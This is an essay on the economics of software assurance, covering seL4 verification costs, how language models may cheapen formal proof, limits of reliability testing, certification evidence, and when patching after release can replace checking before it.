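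Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About 9 of those 20.5 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into proofs about seL4. The total cost was $362 per line of code. The team thought it could write a similar new kernel and prove it correct in 8 person-years, or $127 per line. That is twice what a standard cost model predicts for a kernel of that size with no special assurance.

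For comparison, the team used the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. Its highest level is EAL7, and an industry rule of thumb is that EAL6 costs $1,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the team's research group, calculates that EAL6 would cost about $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4 and give less assurance than the proof.

| Software | Cost per line | Basis |
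|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firmware | $20–40 | One author's data |
| Level A aircraft software | Up to $80 | Twice the top firmware figure |
| A second kernel like seL4, with proof | $127 | The team's forecast |
| seL4, with proof | $362 | The team's effort figures, mostly estimates |
| EAL6 certification | $1,000 | Industry rule of thumb |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Kernel code is harder to write, line for line, than most firmware, and the seL4 figures exclude certification, which some buyers would still need. The team kept weekly records for some later proofs, but describes its figures for the original correctness proof as rough, conservative estimates. The comparison still suggests that proof may be the cheaper way to get very high assurance when a customer already demands it. For everyone else, it costs several times as much as ordinary code.

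Several things would change the price for another project. Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that verifying code not designed for verification would cost significantly more. Changes also add to the cost, since small optimizations that took the seL4 team a day to write took two or three days to verify. But once the team had proved that the code matched its specification, it could prove further properties from the much simpler specification alone. Klein said proving one such property, integrity, which limits what each program can modify, cost a twentieth as much as the original proof.

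Costs like these make proof hard to buy in small amounts. Galois says that proving a large theorem gives a client little benefit until near the end, while a few tests will probably find a few bugs. The cost of proof is also hard to predict. When Galois verified part of Amazon's cryptographic library, it first proved the code correct for fixed key sizes and then for any size. The second proof took nearly as much work as the first, although the two seemed very similar. Galois recommends using cheap methods such as code review and testing first, which follows the marginal rule because those methods remove the most risk per dollar.

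Proof can recover some of its cost. CompCert is a formally verified compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

### Language models and the price of proof

By 2016, the seL4 group was already aiming to make verified software no more expensive than ordinary code (microkerneldude, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*). Language models have since made that seem more plausible.

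Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. For most systems, he wrote, proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. The seL4 proof took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. Language models are now getting good at writing proofs. They make mistakes, but a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. Kleppmann said that an expert still had to guide the process, but thought it could become fully automatic within a few years.

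The trading firm Jane Street has acted on similar reasoning. It had avoided formal methods for 25 years, outside special cases such as hardware design, because it did not think they were worth the cost even for its most critical software. In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, Minsky (2026) announced in June that the firm was building a team to work on them. He wrote that language models had lowered the cost of formal methods and raised their benefit. Programmers now spend a lot of time checking code that models have written, and proof could take over some of that checking. Proof also gives the models feedback they can use to solve harder problems. Minsky added that models still need human help to complete complex proofs.

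Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), the company's account of its own work, reports that leading models often missed bugs when asked to review code, but found them when asked to prove the same code correct.

Minsky gives no new cost per line, and Kleppmann's article is a forecast, so these sources show that firms' expectations have changed but not how far the price falls. The economic rule can still show how a given fall would change which proofs are worth buying. The seL4 team forecast 8 person-years for a second kernel. The proof accounts for 6 of them, or about $830,000. A developer facing a $100 million loss should buy that proof if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.83 percentage points. If the price fell to a tenth, the same reduction in the chance of failure would justify a proof against a $10 million loss.

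Suppose every kind of assurance work becomes ten times cheaper, so that $1 million buys what used to cost $10 million. For the first curve in the previous section, the best amount to spend is then 0.2 × ln(L), where L is the loss in millions of dollars.

| Loss ($ million) | Best spending, old price ($ million) | Chance of failure | Best spending, new price ($ million) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
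| 10 | 0 | 20% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2% | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.2% | 1.4 | 0.02% |

A tenfold fall in price has the same effect on the chance of failure as a tenfold rise in the loss. Developers with a lot at stake spend less and get more assurance. The developer with only $10 million at stake, who had no reason to spend anything at the old price, should now spend half a million. That would extend careful verification to software that has never had it, roughly as Kleppmann predicts.

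A severity table doesn't adjust to the price of assurance. If proof became cheap, level D software would still have to meet 26 objectives, and IEC 61508's strongest recommendation of formal proof would still be given only at SIL4, until a committee revised the standards. Ignoring price stops developers from bargaining the requirements down when assurance is expensive, but it also keeps the requirements from rising when assurance gets cheap.

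### The specification does not get cheaper as fast

However cheap proof becomes, someone still has to decide what the specification should say. Kleppmann expects this to become the main difficulty. He thinks models can help by translating between formal and ordinary language, though the translation may lose subtleties. He also thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

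The seL4 figures support him on the second point, since the main specification took about four person-months. But if a second kernel's specification took the same time, and the rest of the 6 person-years forecast for the proof work shrank to a tenth, the specification's share of the total would rise from about 6% to 37%. If the rest shrank to a hundredth, that share would be about 85%, and further progress in writing proofs would save very little effort.

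Four months also understates the work needed to get the specification right. The first stage of the proof led the team to make about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to a more detailed model of the kernel. About half of all these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, while some only made the proof easier. So the team was partly working out what the kernel should do while trying to prove that it did it. An automatic prover might expose the same problems when a proof fails, but a person would still have to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

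Customers have trouble with this even when experts do the work. Galois says its clients usually can't understand the theorem they are paying for, which may run to a thousand lines. For Amazon's library, it wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats to explain what the proofs covered. People tend to drop such caveats as they pass the result along within a company, and the publicity department ends up announcing that the system has no bugs.

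Therefore, even if proof cost nothing, it would not reduce the risk of a mistaken specification. The developer would do more good by spending the next dollar on time with the pilots or nurses who will use the system and can say whether the specification describes what they need.

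## Whether the benefit of assurance can be known

To apply the economic rule, a developer has to know the software's probability of failure before and after the assurance work. For ordinary software, testing can often provide those figures. Where a failure would be disastrous, the acceptable probability is too low to observe directly, so the developer has to infer it from other evidence.

### How much testing can show

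Suppose a program in use fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r needs a failure-free run long enough that a program failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Solving e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives a run of about 3/r hours.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy running |
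|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The bottom row shows the limit that regulators set for failures that could destroy an airliner. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but 10,000 copies would still have to run for 34 years without a failure in any of them.

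The same arithmetic applies to software that acts only when called on. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, says that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one input in a thousand takes about 5,000 tests, provided none finds a bug. If testing has already found ten bugs, the developer then needs closer to 20,000 tests that find no bugs. Jackson points out that finding bugs is evidence of more to come, although many programmers feel it should make them more confident.

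In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined whether statistical models offered a way around these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A reliability growth model tracks how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extends the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the reliability required of flight controls after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that, for the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

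They found an exception for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives only one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same level of reliability takes about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for t hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Such a person would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

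Computers have become much faster since then, so testers can simulate far more hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

These limits create a problem for the economic rule because the cost of confirming a low failure probability grows much faster than the amount worth spending to reach it. On the first curve in the earlier worked example, the developer should stop when $2 million of expected loss remains. If L is the loss in millions of dollars, the failure probability is then 2/L, and confirming it takes 1.5L failure-free trials. Suppose each trial is a simulated mission that costs $1,000. With $1 billion at stake, the developer should spend $9.2 million to reach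 that probability, and confirming it costs another $1.5 million. With $100 billion at stake, the developer should spend only $18.4 million to reach the required probability, but confirming it costs $150 million, which the developer may be unable to afford.

### Track records, redundancy and proof

Besides test results, a developer's record is evidence of reliability, since a company that has always produced reliable software will probably do so again. In Littlewood and Strigini's simple version of this argument, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still almost 5%. The calculation also assumes that the next product is just like the others, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

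A second reply relies on redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

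The evidence is against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. They accept that redundancy improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

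Testing can't show that versions fail independently in a very reliable system either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The developer might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

Proof seems more promising, since it covers every input. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes, and that learning it was wrong would not show how often the software fails. A proof is also about a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993 they thought that proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it had not yet done so for any. The seL4 kernel is arguably the closest example today, although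 its proof still relies on assumptions about the hardware.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the improvement is not dramatic. One alternative is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite a guideline for the British nuclear industry under which an analyst could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Anyone who needed a lower figure for the plant had to add a separate safety mechanism.

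Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that the reliability of critical software can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be measured. They wrote that the limit depends on the system, and that a nuclear protection program of a few lines has little in common with air traffic control.

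### Rushby's puzzle

Regulators want no catastrophic failure over the lifetime of all the aircraft of one type, and they express this as a maximum probability of such a failure per hour. Systems engineers then pass the requirement down to the software. But software assurance teams review documents, trace requirements into the code and check that tests exercise every part of it, and none of these activities produces a probability of failure.

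The computer scientist John Rushby calls this a conundrum. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) explains that DO-178B, the version of the aviation guidance then in wide use, had 65 objectives for software that had to fail less than once in 10 million hours. For software that had to be a hundred times more reliable, it had 66 objectives and required more independent checking. It's hard to see why these additions should make failures a hundred times rarer.

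His answer, developed with Littlewood, begins with what a software failure is. A bug causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, so the only chance involved is whether they arise. Assurance work reveals little about how often that happens. It gives people reasons to believe that the program has no such bug. Rushby calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Since a perfect program contributes nothing to the chance of failure,

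P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Assurance work lowers the probability that the software is imperfect, and testing provides evidence about how often it would fail if it is. Suppose a nuclear regulator requires a protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. If the assurance work justifies 90% confidence that the software is perfect, the tests only have to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a 10% chance of imperfection multiplied by that rate is one in 10,000. That takes about 3,000 failure-free demands.

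This explains how reviews and proofs can affect a probability of failure at all, but it depends on some demanding assumptions:

- Perfection has to mean meeting the safety needs of the whole system, not just matching the specification. Rushby says that every aircraft incident due to software had its root in flawed requirements, so this is where most of the doubt should lie.
- Someone has to put a number on the chance of imperfection. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem with the same assurance, and asking what share would be perfect. Nobody can collect that sample, so in practice the number is a judgment.
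- The two factors have to be separate in the assessor's mind, or the assessor can't simply multiply their average values.

The last assumption can easily fail. Suppose an assessor doesn't know whether a team was careful or careless and thinks the two equally likely. A careful team's program has a 1% chance of being imperfect and, if imperfect, fails once in 10,000 demands. For a careless team, the figures are 19% and 19 in 10,000. Multiplying the averages, 10% and one in 1,000, gives a failure rate of one in 10,000. But the true average rate is about 1.8 in 10,000, because the program more likely to be imperfect would also fail more often if it were. Rushby notes that more cautious methods exist for such cases.

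His approach also restores part of the case for redundancy. Suppose a complex main system has a backup simple enough to have a real chance of being perfect. The probability that both fail is then at most the main system's failure probability times the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both will fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on which emergency arises.

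Backups can still be badly designed. In February 2005, engines on an Airbus A340 lost power on the way from Hong Kong to London because the fuel system had let some tanks run low. The plane had two fuel computers with several layers of backup. One couldn't send its commands, but the software ranked it as the healthier of the two and left it in charge. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

To apply the economic rule with Rushby's formula, a developer has to estimate how much a proof lowers the chance of imperfection and how likely an imperfect program is to cause the loss. The previous section found that a proof costing $830,000 is worth buying against a $100 million loss if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.83 percentage points. Suppose the proof would reduce the chance of imperfection from 50% to 5%, and an imperfect program has a 2% chance of causing the loss. The chance of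 failure then falls by 0.9 points, so the proof is just worth its price. If an imperfect program has only a 1% chance of causing the loss, the proof reduces the expected loss by $450,000 and the developer should not buy it. The developer cannot learn from the proof whether the chance is 1% or 2%.

It can be unclear whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower confidence in a program. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) describes an analysis by Littlewood and Wright of a system that has passed both tests and formal verification. If the tests were harder than first thought and the program still passed them all, an assessor may reasonably suspect that whoever marked them made mistakes. Littlewood and Wright found that this odd result disappears when the verification supports a claim that the program is perfect. Rushby warns that many proofs establish much less, such as that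 a program will never divide by zero.

### Whether certified software fails less

Even if nobody can calculate the benefit of assurance in advance, researchers might still learn it from experience by comparing software that has had more assurance with software that has had less. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) looked for such comparisons and found very few.

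The clearest examples concern security. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, the certification scheme described in the previous section. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analyzed likely threats and ran tools that search code for errors. Before its own evaluation was complete, Windows Server 2003 had critical vulnerabilities at about half the rate of Windows 2000. Among database products, one that had passed several evaluations had more vulnerabilities than one that had passed none. The committee concluded that there was no evidence that evaluated products had fewer vulnerabilities.

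One of the committee's members had taken part in the Microsoft work, and two comparisons are too few to settle the matter. But the committee's explanation makes the result plausible. Evaluators concentrate on security features, such as access controls, while attackers look for mistakes anywhere in the program. The committee compared this to judging a building's security by inspecting the door locks.

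The Windows case also offers some support for the economic argument. Vulnerabilities were common enough that Microsoft could see a large fall in critical ones after it adopted its new methods. A maker of flight controls whose product has never failed can't make the same comparison.

For aircraft software, the committee cited a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney, which found no discernible difference between levels A and B of DO-178B in the number of anomalies left in the software. Many of the anomalies were serious. The main extra requirement at level A is a demanding measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. In a survey of people who used the measure, 59% said it rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did, while 75% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Since the two levels share almost all their objectives, the study is evidence against paying for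 this extra step, but it provides little evidence about the value of the objectives they share.

Even so, aircraft software had an excellent record. The committee thought the industry's culture might explain much of this. People who know that lives depend on their code pay close attention to detail and welcome criticism, and the standard may help mainly by encouraging these habits. If so, a company without that culture could meet every objective in the standard and benefit much less.

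In the summary of its report, a National Academies committee called claims of extraordinary dependability based only on following a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It wanted developers to present evidence about the particular system instead, and the industry to collect data on failures. The failure data matter more for basing assurance spending on the cost of failure, which requires knowing what each kind of assurance work achieves on average.

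In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, the general safety standard, had not agreed on what reliability a developer could claim after following the practices for a given level.

The aviation record has also become harder to interpret. In 2013 Rushby could say that no plane had crashed because of software, but he didn't know why. The assurance process might be producing software that is almost certainly perfect, or it might be achieving much less, with the rest of the safety coming from extensive testing of whole aircraft. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software was doing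 what its designers had specified, which fits Rushby's view that errors in requirements are the main danger.

### How sure a certifier has to be

A certifier has to approve or reject a system even when the evidence is this poor. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not establish some things about the Airbus A320's software "to a fully verifiable level". It had certified the aircraft anyway. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how the cost of a mistake should affect what people accept as true.

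The philosopher Richard Rudner took up this question in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
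5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). His argument can also be set out in steps:

1. People may use the same hypothesis in many decisions, with different amounts at stake.
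2. No single standard of evidence suits all those decisions.
3. A scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis therefore can't have applied the right standard for everyone.
4. A probability is useful to all of them, because each can combine it with their own stakes.
5. So scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it.

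A certifier can't just report a probability, as Jeffrey advises scientists to do, because a certifier must decide whether to approve the system. But engineers can estimate the probability of failure and leave the certifier to decide whether it is low enough. Suppose a system will bring $10 million in benefits if it works. The engineers report a 90% chance that its software is perfect and a 10% chance that it has a flaw nobody could repair. With the flaw, the system would have a 5% chance of failing, so its overall chance of failure is 0.5%. The certifier could order a check that would be certain to reveal the flaw if it exists.

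| Cost of a failure | Approve on present evidence? | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Yes | Nothing |
| $1 billion | Yes | $4.05 million |
| $3 billion | No | $9 million |

With $100 million at stake, the certifier should approve the system even if it has the flaw, so the check could not change the decision. At $1 billion, approving without the check is worth $4.95 million on average. With the check, the certifier would approve the system only if it is perfect, and doing so is worth $9 million on average. At $3 billion, the certifier should refuse the system if no one does the check.

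The engineers' estimate is the same in every row. A higher cost of failure is a good reason to want more evidence, but not to think the software more or less reliable. This is easy to forget once a standard has tied the amount of work to the severity of failure. Doing the work prescribed for systems that need a failure rate of one in a billion doesn't show that a system has that rate unless the work achieves it, though a developer may assume that it does. DO-178B's drafts said that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not deserve enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as requiring a very low probability and then, since nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

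Jeffrey's division of labor is harder to maintain in practice than in the table. A tester has to decide whether a strange reading counts as a failure, and whether the simulated inputs are close enough to real ones. These choices change the reported probability, and it seems reasonable to make them more cautiously when lives are at stake, which supports Rudner. But if the tester adds a safety margin without saying so, the certifier can't tell how much of the final figure comes from evidence and how much from caution. It would be better to report the result under each interpretation and let the certifier choose. Littlewood and Strigini similarly want engineers to state how confident they are in a claim as well as the claim itself. If the evidence can't support the required figure, they think the decision to accept a weaker one belongs in public debate about acceptable risk.

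### When the calculation might be wrong

Even an honest probability comes from an argument, and the argument may be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which considers very unlikely disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. The calculated risk is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The full risk has a second part:

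P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

When the calculated risk is tiny, the second part can be much larger than the first.

Suppose a system's failure would cost $10 billion, and its engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance of failure over its lifetime. The expected loss is then $10,000. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, such as a wrong assumption about how people will use the system, and that with such a flaw the system would have a 1% chance of failing. This possibility adds 100 in a million to the risk. The total risk is then about 101 in a million, and the expected loss is about $1.01 million.

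More work within the same argument can now achieve little. Reducing the calculated risk to zero would save less than $10,000, while halving the chance of a flaw would save about $500,000. A developer who considered only the calculated risk would refuse to pay $100,000 for an outside review of the assumptions, even though the review would save about five times its price if it halved that chance.

The two figures of 1% are guesses, and the answer depends on both. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may be far below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini describe how to avoid guessing this second figure by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the calculation is false. In the example, that puts the risk at just over 1% and the expected loss at about $100 million. This is much too pessimistic for most systems, but it gives the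 developer an upper limit and a good reason to find the weakest assumptions.

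## When fixing bugs after release can replace checking before it

A developer often can't know in advance how much a check will lower the chance of failure. If the developer can put failures right afterwards, one option is to release the software and see what goes wrong. Many firms do this, and for a lot of software they have good reasons.

### The case for releasing early

Users run the features they need on the data they have, so the faults they meet are mostly the ones that matter. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of defects caused about 90% of downtime. A team that tried to remove every defect before release would spend most of its effort on bugs that hardly anyone would notice. Boehm and Basili conclude that testers should concentrate on high-risk situations, which works if they can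 guess what those are. User reports reduce the need to guess. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, wrote in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update.

Early release can also expose mistakes in the specification, which verification would miss. Boehm and Basili point out that people often work out what they want from an interactive system by trying a version of it, so some rework is unavoidable.

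Purdue University's *Market failure of secure software*, a set of lecture slides, lists a vendor's reasons for releasing software early and fixing it later. The vendor starts earning money once the product ships, and the first product on the market often becomes the standard. A patch, an update that repairs a fault, costs little and avoids an expensive recall. Customers also benefit because they can use the program sooner.

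### Why cheap patches lead to earlier release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents the best-known economic model of this choice. In the model, a firm decides when to release its product and how much to invest in patching it. A patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, because copying it costs almost nothing. The more the firm invests in patching, the earlier it can release.

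A simplified calculation shows why the size of the market matters. Suppose that releasing a month early is worth $3 to each customer, that the extra bugs cost each customer $1 before the patches arrive, and that writing the patches costs $100,000 more than fixing the same bugs during testing. If the firm can charge customers for what they gain, early release pays once it has more than 50,000 customers. A carmaker, by contrast, has to pay for every repair. If the benefit and bug costs are the same but a recall costs $5 per car, releasing early loses $3 per car, however many cars the firm sells.

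In the model in the published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The calculation above suggests why. A monopolist charges a high price and so sells to fewer people than could benefit. If 80,000 people could benefit from the program but only 40,000 buy it, the monopolist will test for another month. Society would be better off if the firm charged less and released the program early to all 80,000.

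Competition can lead a firm to release software earlier. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to their model, the firm whose product customers valued more released earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version had more bugs, but the firm invested more in patches. A buggy first version is therefore weak evidence that a firm is serving its customers badly.

The calculation assumes that the bugs harm only customers. If each copy also did $1.50 of harm to people who aren't customers, early release would benefit society only with more than 200,000 customers, but the firm would still release early with more than 50,000. The benefit to society also depends on the cost of patches. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* finds that releasing them can benefit society if they are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

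### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

Many software engineers would object that repairs after release are far too expensive to replace earlier checking. Boehm and Basili say that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times more than doing so during requirements and design, though they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. In *An Ounce of Prevention*, McConnell (2001) says the highest published figure he had seen was 50 to 200 times. Such increases are plausible because one wrong sentence in a requirements document can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

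The evidence that bugs are harder to fix the later they are fixed is old and hard to check. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found that nearly every citation for this effect led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. The book used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, but the individual data points are not public. A later report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and four of the nine were fictitious examples.

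Other articles, such as Synopsys' *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*, cite a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the origins of such claims, looked for the study and described his search in *Rubric*. The figures come from a textbook by Roger Pressman, in which an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cited course notes from 1981. The institute turned out to be a training program for IBM employees, and Bossavit found no claim that it had collected the data. Any projects behind the numbers date from 1981 or earlier.

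Bossavit's findings support the conclusion that nobody has shown the IBM study exists. The newsletter Computer Things goes slightly further and says it doesn't exist. *Diseased disciplines* describes a similar problem with another widely copied chart. People had misquoted it, and its author had admitted in an earlier article that the study did not accurately record repair times, so he had used averages from other studies.

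Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, using a database of 47,376 defect records. Developers logged their working time to the minute, and recorded when each defect entered the product and when someone removed it. For each review or test, the researchers divided the time spent finding defects, fixing them and checking the fixes by the number of defects removed. Some of their figures, in minutes per defect, are below.

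| Mistake made during | Median, found in an early review | Median, found in system testing | Slowest tenth, early review | Slowest tenth, system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 42 or more | 126 or more |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 37 or more | 40 or more |
| Coding | 10 | 13 | 35 or more | 47 or more |

Most of the increases, including all of those in the table, were not statistically significant. The one exception was a threefold rise for planning mistakes found in unit tests.

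Most of these projects were small, with a median length of about two months, and all used the same disciplined development method. The data also stop before delivery, a serious gap when the claim is about bugs in released software. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older sources show costs rising 40-fold or 100-fold before delivery, so a general law of rising costs should have been visible in their own data. That is a good argument against the general law, but it doesn't establish what happens after release.

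Evidence from released software points to a moderate increase in the effort needed to fix a bug after release. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared over 14,000 bugs from open-source projects, half found before release and half after. In C and C++ programs, the bugs found after release took longer to fix and needed more complex changes, while in Java programs the effort was more uniform. *An Industrial Study on the Differences between Pre-Release and Post-Release Bugs*, which covered 37 projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, also found that post-release bugs were more complex to fix.

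Neither comparison shows that delay made the bugs more expensive to fix. Bugs that testing misses differ from the ones it catches, and may have been harder to fix all along. About 82% of the post-release bugs at the bank involved adding code, often because the programmers had left something out. Some of those omissions may have become apparent only once people used the program. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* adds that finding mistakes early can cost more than finding them later. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software.

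### The repair and the harm before it

The 100-to-1 ratio covers only the cost of repair, which is often the smaller part of the loss. In the earlier example of when to stop testing, fixing a bug cost $1,000 before release and $11,000 after. Suppose a late fix costs only $1,500. The first week of testing, which finds ten bugs and costs $20,000, would then save only $5,000, so the firm should release at once. Now suppose each bug also does $9,500 of damage to users before the fix arrives. If the firm counts that damage, each bug caught in testing again saves $10,000, and it should test for 16 weeks as before.

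Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than software of low dependability, but is cheaper to maintain. If maintenance accounts for 70% of the lifetime cost, the two cost about the same overall. Once the estimate includes what defects cost a business that uses the software, such as lost working time and sales, choosing low dependability roughly triples the total cost of ownership for a commercial billing system.

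Thorough checking before release may still be worth its price even if every version of the 100-to-1 claim is wrong. To decide, the developer has to estimate how many people the bug will affect, how much each will lose, and how long it will take to get a working fix to them.

### What a later fix requires

A later fix is a real substitute for earlier checking only under these conditions:

1. Someone notices the failure.
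2. Programmers can find its cause.
3. The fix reaches users in time.
4. The damage is reversible.
5. The fix does no new damage.

Many software failures are harder to notice than a crash. Bernardi and colleagues describe a British breast-screening program in which 50,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received invitations to a final screening. The problem began in 2009 and was discovered in 2018. The specifications and the computer system had defined age differently. It was estimated at the time that between 135 and 270 of the women might have had their lives shortened. The missing invitations produced no error message, and the women had little reason to report a fault.

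The cause of an obvious failure can be hard to find. Bugs that survive testing often appear only under particular running conditions, and a programmer who can't recreate those conditions may have little evidence of the cause. Errors can also persist after their cause is known. Researchers showed in 2004 that spreadsheets could alter gene names, yet a 2021 study found such errors in 30.9% of the articles it examined that came with gene lists in Excel.

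A quick repair may still come too late. In 2021, a fault in routing software at the French telephone company Orange cut off emergency numbers for seven hours. Engineers restored the service the same day, but Bernardi and colleagues say the outage indirectly caused five deaths. Some failures could even leave nobody able to fix the software.

Fixes can themselves be faulty. Hurley (2022) reported for IT Brew that VMware had released an incomplete patch that attackers could get around, and that five driver fixes from Dell still left Windows open to attack. Other vendors, including Cisco and Google, also released faulty updates. An analyst told Hurley that firms skip full testing because their customers need help immediately. A firm that checks less before release may therefore have to do some of its assurance work later, under more pressure.

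### An ordinary crash

Suppose a drawing program crashes when someone pastes an unusual kind of image. The program sends a report to its maker, a programmer finds the mistake, and an update reaches users three weeks later. A user loses a few minutes of work in each crash. This bug meets all the conditions reasonably well, so fixing it after release is sensible.

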